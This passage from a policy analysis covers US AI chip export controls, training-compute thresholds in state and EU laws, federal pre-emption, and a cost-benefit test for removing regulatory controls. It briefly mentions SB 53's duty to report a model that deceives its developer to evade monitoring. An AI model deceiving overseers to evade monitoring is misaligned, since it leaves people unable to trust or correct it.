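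Rhodium Group's estimates help show what the two sides disagree about. Rhodium compared the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, both at home and through rentals. In the looser scenario, Chinese firms rent through large American cloud companies. In the tighter one, the United States stops smuggling and foreign rentals and withdraws the H200 licences.

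| American computing power as a multiple of China's | Looser controls | Tighter controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 | 12 |
| 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 5 | 17 |
| 2030, if it grows quickly | 3 | 5 |

Within each row, tighter controls leave China with much less. But the 2030 rows are based on the assumption that American policy doesn't affect China's production, which critics of the controls deny. If they are right and tighter controls turn slow growth into fast growth, we should compare looser controls with slow growth to tighter controls with fast growth. The multiple is 5 in both cases, so tighter controls would not increase the lead in 2030, though they would still have produced a much bigger lead in 2027.

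How much that early lead matters depends on what happens when AI systems do most of the work of building their successors, which is disputed. If this soon gives the leader an advantage that nobody can overcome, 2027 matters far more than 2030. Rhodium Group associates this view with Anthropic, which has also argued that American developers can slow down for safety only if Chinese ones do too. Huang and others expect AI to keep developing more or less normally, in which case the later years matter at least as much. Neither side can prove its forecast, and a lead in computing power is only a rough measure of protection, because it doesn't show how likely an accident is or whether a smaller Chinese laboratory would take more risks to catch up.

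These estimates also combine three changes, so they can't show what withdrawing the H200 licences alone would do. But Rhodium Group concludes that any coherent policy, loose or tight, requires the government to stop smuggling and unregulated renting first. This makes sense even for those who want China to depend on American chips, since a customer who can get them from a smuggler doesn't need Washington's permission.

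The offer of H200 chips to China is the closest thing to a test of the critics' argument, and the result went against them. If American restrictions were the main reason for China's drive to make its own chips, an offer of several hundred thousand good ones should have slowed it, but Beijing kept going. The test isn't clean, because the offer came with conditions and a new American tariff on the same class of chip, and a later president could have withdrawn it. Still, even if controls started the drive, removing them may not stop it, just as people who switch to a substitute often don't switch back. The critics could therefore be right about what the controls did in 2022 but wrong about what to do in 2027.

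### If the Bureau had enforced or repaired the 2025 rule

If the AI Diffusion Rule had been enforced, there would have been no doubt about Chinese subsidiaries, because the licence requirement would have been in force wherever it appeared in the regulations. The rule's effect on renting would have varied by country. INF Tech's supplier would have needed a licence, since its chips were about three times the limit for the small-order exemption. But Indonesia's cap had room for nine such installations, so the Bureau might well have granted the licence, perhaps with conditions on Chinese customers. Japan was in the top tier, so the Japanese provider could probably have bought the chips for Tencent much as it did. The rule would not have affected data centres in the United States. Smugglers would have had fewer chips to divert from the middle-tier countries, but not from the United States, where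 SemiAnalysis thinks most smuggled chips come from.

Enforcing the rule would also have weakened protection in some ways. The Bureau's small staff would have had to process applications from more than a hundred countries while also inspecting buyers and investigating smugglers. Governments angry about their tier might have been slower to help with those investigations. On balance, the enforced rule would probably have kept more chips from Chinese developers than the policy that followed, because so little replaced it for a year and a half. The size of the difference is unknown.

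Repairing the rule looks better than either keeping it whole or dropping it. In May 2025 the Bureau could have suspended the caps and tiers, which had caused most of the protests, and kept licences for the few countries where diversion was most likely. It did roughly that in November 2026. It could also have added a control on foreign data centres in May 2025, since it already had the legal power to attach conditions to chip exports. Congress had been debating remote access since 2024, so ignorance doesn't explain the delay. The administration wanted to promote American exports, and Tan thinks it may also have deliberately held off on restricting cloud access to keep some leverage in reserve. The repair would therefore have needed a change of aim as well as better drafting.

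The smaller repair, confirming in May 2025 that the duty on sales to Chinese subsidiaries still applied, would not have conflicted with any of the government's aims. By the Bureau's own account, the duty had been in force the whole time, so confirming it would not have lost any revenue or goodwill that the government meant to keep. But someone had to check what the AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed, as well as what it had added, to see that the repair was needed. A comparison of the regulations before and after January 2025 would have shown that the older duty had moved from one section to another.

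The value of that confirmation depends on how many chips Chinese subsidiaries bought in the meantime. The licence applications due by 17 February 2027 may provide the first partial count, if the Bureau asks each data centre who owns its chips and when they arrived.

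## Whether to drop training-compute thresholds

Unlike the chip rules, which limit who can get computing power, a training-compute threshold only determines which developers must assess their models' risks, publish safety plans and report incidents. Dropping it would affect protection only through those duties. Many people who want strict AI laws dislike the threshold as much as those who want no AI laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts that when California's governor vetoed an earlier bill in 2024, he wrote that rules aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

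### Counting operations

A developer can estimate training computation from the size of the model and of its training data:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments a model reads. For each token, training takes about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the weight should change. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time also gives an estimate of the total. At 40% of top speed, 20,000 H100s would need about 53 days for the same run. A cloud provider could make this second estimate from its billing records without seeing the model.

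Laws differ on what else counts towards training compute. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian statute, includes computation used for any later fine-tuning (further training for particular uses), reinforcement learning or other material changes to the model. A recital to the European Union's AI Act also mentions computation used to generate artificial training data.

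Legislators like training compute as a measure because developers know it early. A company has to reserve its chips months ahead, so it can tell roughly whether a model will cross the threshold before there is a model to test. Among models built at about the same time with similar methods, those trained with more compute also tend to be more capable. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how early developers can tell whether the definition covers them, how simple it is and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute is simple and known early, but outsiders rarely have the chip records they would need to verify it.

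### The thresholds in four laws

| Law | Computation test | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, lower tier | 10^23 | None | Technical documents and a copyright policy |
| EU AI Act, upper tier | 10^25, or designation by the European AI Office | None | Evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, protect against theft |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | None | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 15 days |
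| SB 53, large developers | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million a year | The same, plus a published safety framework and risk assessments |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million for the heavier duties | Similar to California's, but incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million for the heavier duties | Similar to California's, plus independent audits |

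SB 53's revenue test applies only to the law's heavier duties, although CSIS describes the whole law as covering only developers with revenue of at least $500 million. A start-up with no sales must still publish a transparency report and report incidents once it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. New York's law has the same structure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that companies that only use, host or build on other firms' models have no duties under the New York law.

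New York originally defined its large developers by computation too. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the legislature replaced that definition with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027. Sources differ on the Illinois deadline for incident reports. CSIS gives it as 15 days, while Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives it as 72 hours.

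In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI listed three models trained with more than 10^26 operations and about fifteen trained with between 10^25 and 10^26. The true numbers are probably higher, because leading developers now rarely publish the figures outsiders need to estimate training compute.

### How dangerous models escape

As training methods improve, a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. If it keeps halving every eight months, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in a little over two years. The paper's data end in 2023, so the present rate may be different, but few people think progress has stopped.

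Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computation when it runs. Curl and Rozenshtein call OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, a sudden and significant leap in mathematics. Training-compute thresholds don't count this computation, though SB 53 does count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason. Someone who wants a dangerous capability this way has to pay for chips every time the model runs. The more the capability depends on computation at run time, the more regulators have to rely on chip and cloud controls to limit it.

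Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, is harder to address. The new model may need only a small fraction of the original's computation, even counting the computation used to produce the answers. By the usual estimate of two operations per weight per token, a model with 400 billion weights could write a trillion tokens of training data with 8 × 10^23 operations, less than a hundredth of California's threshold. New York's legislators drafted a separate tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million to train, probably because of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, but later dropped the tier. CSIS thinks they recognised that some other technique might produce small, powerful models that the tier would have missed.

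A developer could also stop training just below the threshold. Epoch AI lists fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 and only three above, but this is weak evidence of avoidance because few companies can afford larger runs, and the list would probably look much the same without any law. Models clustered at around 90% of the threshold, rather than spread out below it, would be better evidence. California's law gives smaller developers little reason to stay below the threshold. Their transparency report covers little more than contact details, release date, languages and intended uses, and a company that has spent a fortune on training would hardly weaken its model to avoid writing one. It would also have to stop improving the model, since later training counts towards the threshold.

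### A first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the standard defence of these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They accepted that training compute is a crude measure of risk, but argued that regulators should use it as a first filter to pick out models to examine more closely, not to decide which safeguards a model needs. On this view, it doesn't matter much if the threshold catches some harmless models, because the closer examination will clear them.

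The reply is weaker for models that the threshold misses. Suppose 200 general-purpose models come out in a year, five of them dangerous, and the threshold selects 20 models, including four of the five. Testing 20 models instead of 200 saves a great deal of work and misses only one dangerous model. But if better training methods later bring two more of the five below the threshold, the regulator will miss three, and its tests on the remaining 18 models won't reveal this. The regulator therefore needs some way to select models below the threshold for testing as well.

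The argument was easier to make in 2024, before models like o1 had shown how much run-time computation could add to a model's capabilities, but legislators have since put parts of it into law. The European AI Office can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk. In California, SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe the capability thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The law therefore already has a capability test after the computation test, although developers write the capability test themselves and it doesn't apply to models below 10^26 operations.

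### What depends on the number

SB 53's definitions build on one another. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a frontier developer is someone who trains one, and a large frontier developer is a frontier developer with enough revenue. The effect of deleting the threshold therefore depends on which words the legislature strikes out. If it struck out only the number, every general-purpose model would become a frontier model, and a university laboratory that trained a small one would have to publish transparency reports. If it struck out the whole definition, nobody would have any duties under the law. Anyone who proposes to drop the threshold should say which change they mean.

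The table assumes the legislature chooses to strike out the whole definition.

| What depends on the threshold | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks of large developers | Developers may withdraw or weaken them without explanation |
| Incident reports | State offices have to learn of incidents from employees, victims or the press |
| Independent audits in Illinois | No developer has to commission one |
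| The EU's presumption of systemic risk | Officials have to designate every model individually |
| Proposed reports by cloud providers on large training runs | Providers have no definition of "large" |

These duties are modest, so deleting them might not reduce protection much at first. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework with only a cursory description of its risk controls, and that California has no realistic way to demand more. In Illinois, companies will pay their own auditors, which rewards auditors who cause the least trouble. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the audits don't start until 2028.

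The legal duty to publish a framework is useful even though most leading developers published one before any law required it. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, and prohibits misleading statements about whether the developer follows it. Without these requirements, a developer under pressure from a rival could quietly abandon an expensive test. Incident reports probably add more, because companies have less reason to volunteer bad news. California will publish its first annual summary of them in 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how much they reveal.

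### Deleting it or changing it

| Change | What it would newly cover | What it would still miss | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower 10^26 to 10^25 | About fifteen more models on Epoch AI's list | Most distilled models; gains from run-time computation | Yes |
| Add a capability test | Small models that prove dangerous | Models that nobody tests, or tests badly | No |
| Use developer size alone | Small and distilled models from large companies | Laboratories with rich investors and few sales | Usually |
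| Delete it | Nothing | Everything | – |

Lowering the threshold would be the simplest fix, but at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, a tenfold cut would offset only a little over two years of progress. It would also add less in California than the table suggests, because developers who offer their models in Europe already face duties at 10^25. The gain would come mainly from American transparency reports and from models that developers don't offer in Europe.

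A capability test tracks potential harm most closely. But if it replaced the computation test, someone would have to test every model to find out which ones needed testing, and developers would learn their duties only after paying for the training run. Keeping the computation test and adding a capability test when there is some reason to suspect a smaller model would largely avoid these problems. An early version of SB 53 had a weak form of this. If the Attorney General found that smaller developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, he would have needed the legislature's permission to cover them. The European power to designate a model directly is faster but gives officials more discretion.

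Developer size, measured by revenue, is easy to verify from company accounts, and a large company couldn't escape its duties by training more efficiently. But a laboratory could raise billions from investors and train a very dangerous model before it had any revenue. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill of June 2026, would use both a compute test and a revenue test, and would exempt any developer with revenue below $50 million, however large its model. SB 53, by contrast, requires such a developer to report incidents. A revenue test therefore works better for deciding who should bear expensive duties than who should report an accident.

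On this evidence, dropping the threshold would remove several duties without improving any other control. It would increase protection only if the threshold caused harm by falsely reassuring people, as California's governor feared, or if dropping it freed officials to do something more useful. State offices spend little on these duties, so freeing officials from them would help only slightly. A power to cover dangerous models below the threshold would address the false reassurance more directly.

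### Two thresholds the United States removed

The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Developers planning a training run above it had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the security of the weights and the results of safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports, but the rule was still unfinished when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

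The revocation removed the legal basis for only part of the proposed rule on cloud customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department had proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models with potential for cyberattacks. The reporting requirement depended on the 2023 order alone, but the identity checks were also supported by the 2021 order, which stayed in force. The department left both parts unfinished. A reviewer who looked only at the list of revoked duties would have missed the identity checks, which had lost political support even though the department still had the legal authority to require them.

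Revoking the order also removed the chance to check developers' figures against cloud providers' reports, which neither California nor New York requires. California's vetoed 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have put duties on operators of large computing clusters, but later state laws apply only to developers and, in Illinois, auditors.

From January 2025 until SB 53 took effect in January 2026, no general American law required developers to report on large training runs. Voluntary agreements filled part of the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to let the government's AI testing centre evaluate their models before release, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in 2026. A June 2026 order invites other companies to do the same. These agreements may produce better information than the old reports because government testers can examine the models themselves, but a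 developer with something to hide can decline to take part.

The other removal concerned model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule created a new export classification, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models that took 10^26 operations or more to train. Oddly, a developer might need a licence to send weights to a guarded data centre abroad but needed none to publish the same weights for anyone to download. The Bureau never enforced the control, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 chip rule deleted the classification. The deletion probably changed little in practice, since companies already guard their unpublished weights for commercial reasons, but it did remove a ready-made definition that officials could have used in an emergency.

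### Blocking access to Anthropic's models

The government had already tried a replacement. On 12 June 2026, the Bureau told Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their cyber capabilities. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew the models from everyone (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). The government had reversed its decision on Fable 5 by the beginning of July.

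Unlike a threshold, an order like this lets officials target a model with a known dangerous ability, however much compute its training used. It can also work within hours. But this order came after release, when foreign users had already had access, and it depended on somebody noticing the problem. It controlled access to a service, while 4E091 dealt with the transfer of weights. If a company plans to copy its weights to an insecure data centre abroad, the government may not hear of the plan in time to write an order. So such an order could replace the weight control only in cases the government already knows about.

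Bullock describes the legal authority for the order as ad hoc and open to doubt, with no proper process for the company. The order may have relied on classification 4E091, which was still in the regulations in June, but a reviewer would need to see the order to confirm this. If it did, deleting the classification in November made the next order harder to defend in court.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think such orders lower protection because foreign customers learn to use Chinese models instead. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised access without borders. Z.ai could not have built the model in a day, so the order can have influenced only the timing and the advertising. Chinese open models had also been gaining users since late 2024. The concern is still reasonable, because customers who fear suddenly losing access have good reason to prefer a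 model whose weights they can keep, and American officials can't recall those weights. If there had been a threshold with published duties, customers would at least have known in advance what to expect.

### Ending state duties before a federal rule begins

Congress could remove all the state thresholds at once by passing a federal law that overrides them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to ban state AI laws for ten years and replace them with almost nothing. That December, a presidential order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, but the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which prefers action by Congress, notes that lawsuits can attack only one law at a time.

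Several federal proposals have followed. The Great American AI Act would create duties much like California's, add licensed auditors and override state laws on model development for three years. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state laws. On 19 November 2026, three members of the House published an outline that would leave states free to go further. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" and promises emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

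None of these is close to becoming law. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had passed committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith thinks that could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws (2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*).

The timing of any federal law could matter as much as its content. Pre-emption could take effect when the president signs the bill, even if the federal duties don't start until an agency writes its rules. If writing those rules takes as long as replacing the AI Diffusion Rule did, developers could release models for eighteen months without a transparency report, and no state office could require them to report an incident. Some incidents would never become known, since companies don't have to reconstruct them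 afterwards. European reporting duties would continue, but those reports go to European officials.

The state duties also matter more than they did while Executive Order 14110 was in force, when a state reporting duty would have overlapped with the federal one. The state laws now impose the only general duties of this kind in the United States, so an official who relies on an assessment from 2024 will underestimate what pre-emption would remove.

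Even an immediate replacement could leave something out. SB 53 requires developers to report when a model deceives them to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum finds that the federal draft omits this kind of incident, though the draft is broader in other respects because it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt.

Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He doesn't object to replacing the three frontier laws with an equivalent federal one. But he worries that the draft would override any law "specifically regulating" model development, and that courts would look at a law's effect as well as its wording. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because its effect was to regulate how slaughterhouses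 operated. By the same reasoning, the draft might override a law on children's chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they train a model. The draft would also block stronger state laws for three years, and states have so far found it much easier than Congress to pass such laws.

### Whether the patchwork weakens safety

States introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. Most complaints about differing state rules concern cost, but the differences could also reduce protection. A safety team that has to prepare three versions of an incident report has less time to investigate the incident. The White House argues that states shouldn't regulate AI development at all because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for national security, according to Biometric Update's *senate republicans press national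 ai framework to preempt states*.

For frontier models, the duplication is less severe than those numbers imply. The three state laws share most of their definitions, and a developer that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's 15-day deadline. Alex Bores, who wrote the New York bill, doesn't want a permanent patchwork either. He says in Tech Brew's *Trump and congressional GOP revive push to block state AI laws* (2025) that state legislators have coordinated their laws and should act as long as Congress doesn't.

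A better argument against the patchwork is that reports of an incident may go to an emergency office in California and a financial regulator in New York, neither of which has much experience with AI. California may pass its reports to the federal government but doesn't have to. Three offices could each see one minor incident and miss a pattern that a single office would recognise. Bullock also argues that only the federal government can build enough expertise to supervise auditors or handle a serious threat to national security, and that it should start now because this takes years. State laws could delay that work if they make Congress feel that the problem is under control.

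This argument strongly supports a federal duty, but gives little reason to end state duties before the federal one is in operation. Congress could require developers to send every state report to a federal office as well, which would bring the information together without removing any state duty. It could also delay pre-emption until the federal duty is in operation. SB 53 already provides for a handover of this kind. California's Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule if the rule is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and must withdraw its acceptance if it no longer is. The provision does not cover safety frameworks or transparency reports, so Congress or California would have to write a similar one for those.

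## Choosing to keep, repair, replace or remove a control

US federal officials who review AI controls are under instructions to find rules to remove. Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), which President Trump signed in January 2025, requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal each time they propose a new one. It also limits the total cost that each agency's rules may add in a year. Neither requirement accounts for what a rule prevents, so repealing a rule that three others depend on counts as much as repealing a useless one.

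The order covers guidance documents and memoranda as well as formal rules. It exempts regulations issued for national security or foreign affairs, which probably includes most chip licences. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 deals specifically with AI. Under the plan, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal rulemaking for the president, is to work with agencies to find, revise or repeal rules that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment". The White House science office is also to ask businesses and the public which rules get in their way. Companies know what a rule costs them but seldom know which other controls use its records, so their replies are better evidence of cost than of the rule's marginal contribution.

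The administration's 2026 regulatory plan lists 702 deregulatory actions, up from 482 in the 2025 plan, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which wants much more deregulation, complains in *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan* that the White House now plays down the ten-for-one target and documents it poorly. Among rules with large economic effects, it found about two deregulatory actions for each conventional new rule.

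Agencies can also remove rules faster than before. National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives* (2025) describes an OMB memorandum that normally gives White House reviewers 28 or 14 days to review a deregulatory action, depending on its complexity. The memorandum also tells agencies to skip public comment when they repeal "facially unlawful" rules. A comment period is one of the few chances outsiders have to point out that another rule depends on the one being repealed. An agency that skips it would have to identify such dependencies itself before the repeal.

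### What official guidance asks for

OMB's Circular A-4 explains how to analyse a regulation. Executive Order 14192 revoked the 2023 version and restored the 2003 one, which has brief but sensible guidance on interactions between provisions. If one provision affects the benefits or costs of another, the analyst should estimate its marginal contribution by comparing the net benefits of the whole rule with and without it. When there are too many combinations to test them all, the analyst can use judgement to choose which to test.

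That advice concerns provisions within a single rule. Analysts account for other rules in the baseline, their forecast of what would happen without the proposed change. Under the circular, analysts should consider whether other regulations will change and how well companies comply with them. A reviewer of an AI control also has to consider whether removing it would change how companies comply, as may have happened with some exporters after May 2025.

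When an analyst can't quantify a benefit, the circular recommends a break-even calculation, which shows how large the benefit would have to be to change the decision. This is useful for AI controls because nobody can estimate precisely how much protection they provide.

The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* (2023) urged OMB to go further and encourage extensive use of real options analysis, a method that puts a value on keeping a choice open. Analysts using it consider how hard a decision is to reverse, how uncertain its effects are and what the government would learn by waiting. The Center was concerned about new regulations that are difficult to revoke, but removing a control can be just as hard to reverse.

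### A test under uncertainty

Let p be the probability that other controls rely on the one under review. If they do, removing it causes a net loss of protection L. If they don't, removal brings a gain in protection G. Either way the government and companies save the control's cost, c. Removal is then the better choice when

p × L < (1 − p) × G + c

Suppose p = 0.3, L = 70, G = 10 and c = 5. The left side is 0.3 × 70 = 21 and the right side is 0.7 × 10 + 5 = 12, so the government should keep the control. If a replacement provides most of what the other controls need and so cuts p to 0.1, the left side falls to 7 and the right side rises to 14. The government should then remove the old control if the replacement costs less than 7, the difference between the two sides.

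Adding c to G requires a judgement about how much money a unit of protection is worth. Officials who don't want to make that judgement can leave c out and compare 21 with 7 in the first case and 7 with 9 in the second. Leaving c out doesn't change the answer in either case, but it sometimes will in others.

G is often zero because removing a control that does nothing leaves protection unchanged. When G is zero and the other figures stay the same, removal is justified only if p is below about 7%.

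The next table shows the net value of removal (the right side of the test minus the left) for other values of p and L, with G = 10 and c = 5.

| Probability that others rely on it | L = 30 | L = 70 | L = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +13 | +11 | +4.5 |
| 10% | +11 | +7 | −6 |
| 30% | +3 | −9 | −48 |
| 50% | −5 | −25 | −90 |
| Break-even probability | 37.5% | 19% | 7% |

The break-even probability is (G + c) / (G + L), or about 19% when L is around 70. A reviewer who can't say whether p is 25% or 40% doesn't need a better estimate, because both figures are well above 19%. She needs one if her range runs from 10% to 30%, because the break-even point falls within it.

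A study could test whether other controls rely on the one under review. If p = 0.3, a study that settled the question completely would have a 70% chance of finding that none do, in which case the government would remove the control and gain 15. Otherwise it would keep the control and be no worse off. The study is therefore worth doing if its expense and any losses from delay total less than 10.5. Real studies miss some cases. If this one detects 80% of the cases where other controls do rely on the one under review, and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers p to about 0.08 and the study is worth 6.6. If it detects fewer than about 46%, it is worth nothing, because p would be too high to justify removal even after a clean result.

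A reviewer should start with inexpensive studies and save expensive modelling for cases where the answer is still close to break-even. For example, a lawyer would have needed a few days at most to find the older duty that had moved into the AI Diffusion Rule.

Removing a control also has to be better than repairing it. In the case with the replacement, removal is worth 7 before subtracting the replacement's cost. If rewording the control would be worth 8 without putting the other controls at risk, rewording is better. Repair tends to be better when the part that other controls use is separate from the part that causes the trouble. For example, a government can move a definition into its own rule, or lift a restriction but keep the duty to report sales.

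### Four ways to remove a control

The loss L depends partly on how the government removes the control, because a loss that officials notice and reverse is smaller than one that continues. Suppose the 70 units consist of 10 a year for seven years. If officials notice the harm after one year and take another year to restore the control, the loss is 20 and the left side of the test falls from 21 to 6. The right side falls only from 12 to about 11, since the restored control costs money again. Removal now passes the test easily, although it failed before. But this calculation applies only to harm that stops when the control returns, and chips exported in the meantime keep running.

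The most cautious method is to bring a replacement into force, check that it works and only then remove the old control. If the replacement fails, protection is no lower than before. Companies have to comply with both for a while, which they will resent, and the old control may never be removed if officials have no reason to hurry. A law can address this by setting an end date for the old control, provided that the replacement has passed a specified test by then. Announcing a replacement is not enough, because p falls only once the replacement is operating.

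When two controls are each useless without the other, a government can change both at once. The November 2026 chip rule did this in a single document, and the Bureau of Industry and Security described its purpose as "further aligning" the rules on remote access with those on physical shipments. Changing both together gives evaders no period when one route is closed and the other is still open. But a dispute over one part can delay the whole package, and it is hard to tell afterwards which change had which effect. A package is also difficult to reverse, because a later government that objects to one part has to work out again how the other parts depend on it.

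A third option is to suspend a control until a fixed date, after which it returns unless officials act to stop it. In November 2025 the Bureau suspended its rule on the subsidiaries of listed companies for a year, and shortly before the year was up it extended the suspension by two months. The rule's text still exists, so officials can restore it without new drafting, and a sensible company won't build a business that depends on the suspension. The decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule had no end date.

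While a control is suspended, buyers can stock up before the date it is due to return, and honest companies may put off investments until they know which rules will apply. Repeated extensions can turn a suspension into a removal that nobody properly decided on. The Bureau of Industry and Security classified its two-month extension as "not significant", a category of rule that doesn't need a full cost–benefit analysis. A trigger, such as a limit on how much computing power Chinese companies rent in a given country, would tie the control's return to evidence, but it would also give people who profit from the suspension a reason to hide that evidence. It is safer to let the control return on a set date unless the evidence shows that its absence did little harm.

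The government can also test removing a control on a small scale. The Action Plan proposes regulatory sandboxes, in which companies and researchers quickly test AI tools under agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and share the results. A regulator could similarly exempt some hospitals from a check on AI systems and compare them with hospitals that still have it. The potential loss is small, the comparison shows the check's effect fairly clearly, and the regulator can end the exemption at any time.

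Testing a removal in one jurisdiction works badly when the activity can move. If the United States exempted one country from chip licences, buyers from the whole region would order through that country. The trial would show a large increase in sales, much of it displaced from elsewhere, and ending the trial would not bring the chips back. A trial can also show too little change, because developers sell the same model in every state. Repealing a duty in Illinois alone might change nothing as long as New York has a similar one, and a reviewer might wrongly conclude that the duty was useless everywhere.

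### What to measure

Whichever method the government chooses, it should start measuring before it announces anything, since people react to announcements. It should also write down in advance which results would lead it to restore the control.

| Measure | Possible sign of harm | How soon | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental prices and contracts | Restricted companies sign more or longer contracts abroad | Weeks for prices, months for contracts | A new generation of chips; general growth in demand |
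| Resale prices of restricted chips | The extra price that smuggled chips command falls | Weeks | Better Chinese chips; official pressure not to buy American ones |
| Licence applications | Fewer applications under duties that are still in force | One to three months | Earlier stockpiling; companies waiting for a new rule |
| Incident reports | Fewer reports from developers, but as many incidents found by others | A year or more | A change in what counts as an incident; more attention from the press |

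These signs are more informative when read together. A fall in the price of smuggled chips could be good news if buyers have lost interest in them. But if rentals to the same buyers rise at the same time, it is more likely that an easier route has opened. A fall in licence applications after a removal is especially important to check, because it may show that companies have stopped obeying a neighbouring rule. The Bureau could check by calling a few regular applicants, which would take days instead of months.

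Prices for rented computing power are often set in private contracts. The Action Plan would have the government help develop spot and forward markets for computing power, so that start-ups and academics don't have to sign long contracts with large cloud companies. A public spot price would also help reviewers, as California's hourly electricity price helped economists diagnose the crisis there. The price wouldn't show who the customers were, so reviewers would still need the ownership records that cloud providers and data centres collect.

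All these measures need a baseline. Suppose Chinese companies rent 100 units of computing power in a country, the government removes a control, and a year later they rent 160. If the analyst assumes that rentals would otherwise have stayed at 100, she will attribute 60 units to the removal. If rentals were already growing by 50% a year, she should expect 150 anyway and attribute only 10. If growth would have slowed to 20% anyway, the right figure is 40. The economist Dale Whittington argues that analysts should routinely use several baselines that change over time, because an analyst who reports only one can choose it to get the answer she wants. Here she would report a range of 10 to 40 and explain that it depends on the assumed growth rate.

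### Better rules, staff and bargaining

People who want to remove a control often argue that it makes a better one less likely to pass, perhaps because legislators think they have dealt with the problem. If this is true, the benefit of improving the better control's chances belongs on the right side of the test. Suppose the better control would be worth 40, and removing the present one raises the better control's chance of becoming law from 20% to 40%. This adds 8 to the right side, raising it from 12 to 20, which is still slightly below the 21 on the left, so removal isn't justified. If the chance rose to 50%, the right side would total 24 and removal would be justified.

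It is easy to claim that removing a flawed control will make way for a better one, so a reviewer should ask for a draft of the better control, the names of legislators who would support it only after the old one was gone, and their reasons. Removal can also make a replacement less likely by making it seem less urgent.

The argument that a bad control takes up enforcement staff's time is easier to check, since time records show how many hours the control takes. A promise that the agency will keep those staff positions should come before the control is removed. The agency can often test the argument by moving a few people to other enforcement work for six months and counting what they find.

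Some controls have a value in negotiation that has little to do with what they prevent. The United States suspended its rule on subsidiaries as part of a trade truce with China, as DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports. When Washington extended that suspension by two months, Beijing also extended one of its own by two months. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) explains that in April 2025 China had barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 American organisations. Exporters still have to apply for a licence while the ban is suspended, so the Chinese government can keep track of who buys what.

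A government that has repealed a control can no longer offer to lift it in exchange for concessions, which is a reason to prefer suspension over repeal during talks. But a concession from another country counts as protection only if it lowers the expected harm from AI. More rare earths for American factories may be worth having, but that benefit should be counted separately. Officials can also use bargaining value as an excuse to keep a bad control indefinitely, so those who rely on it should say what they would accept in exchange and by when.

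### Who has to prove what

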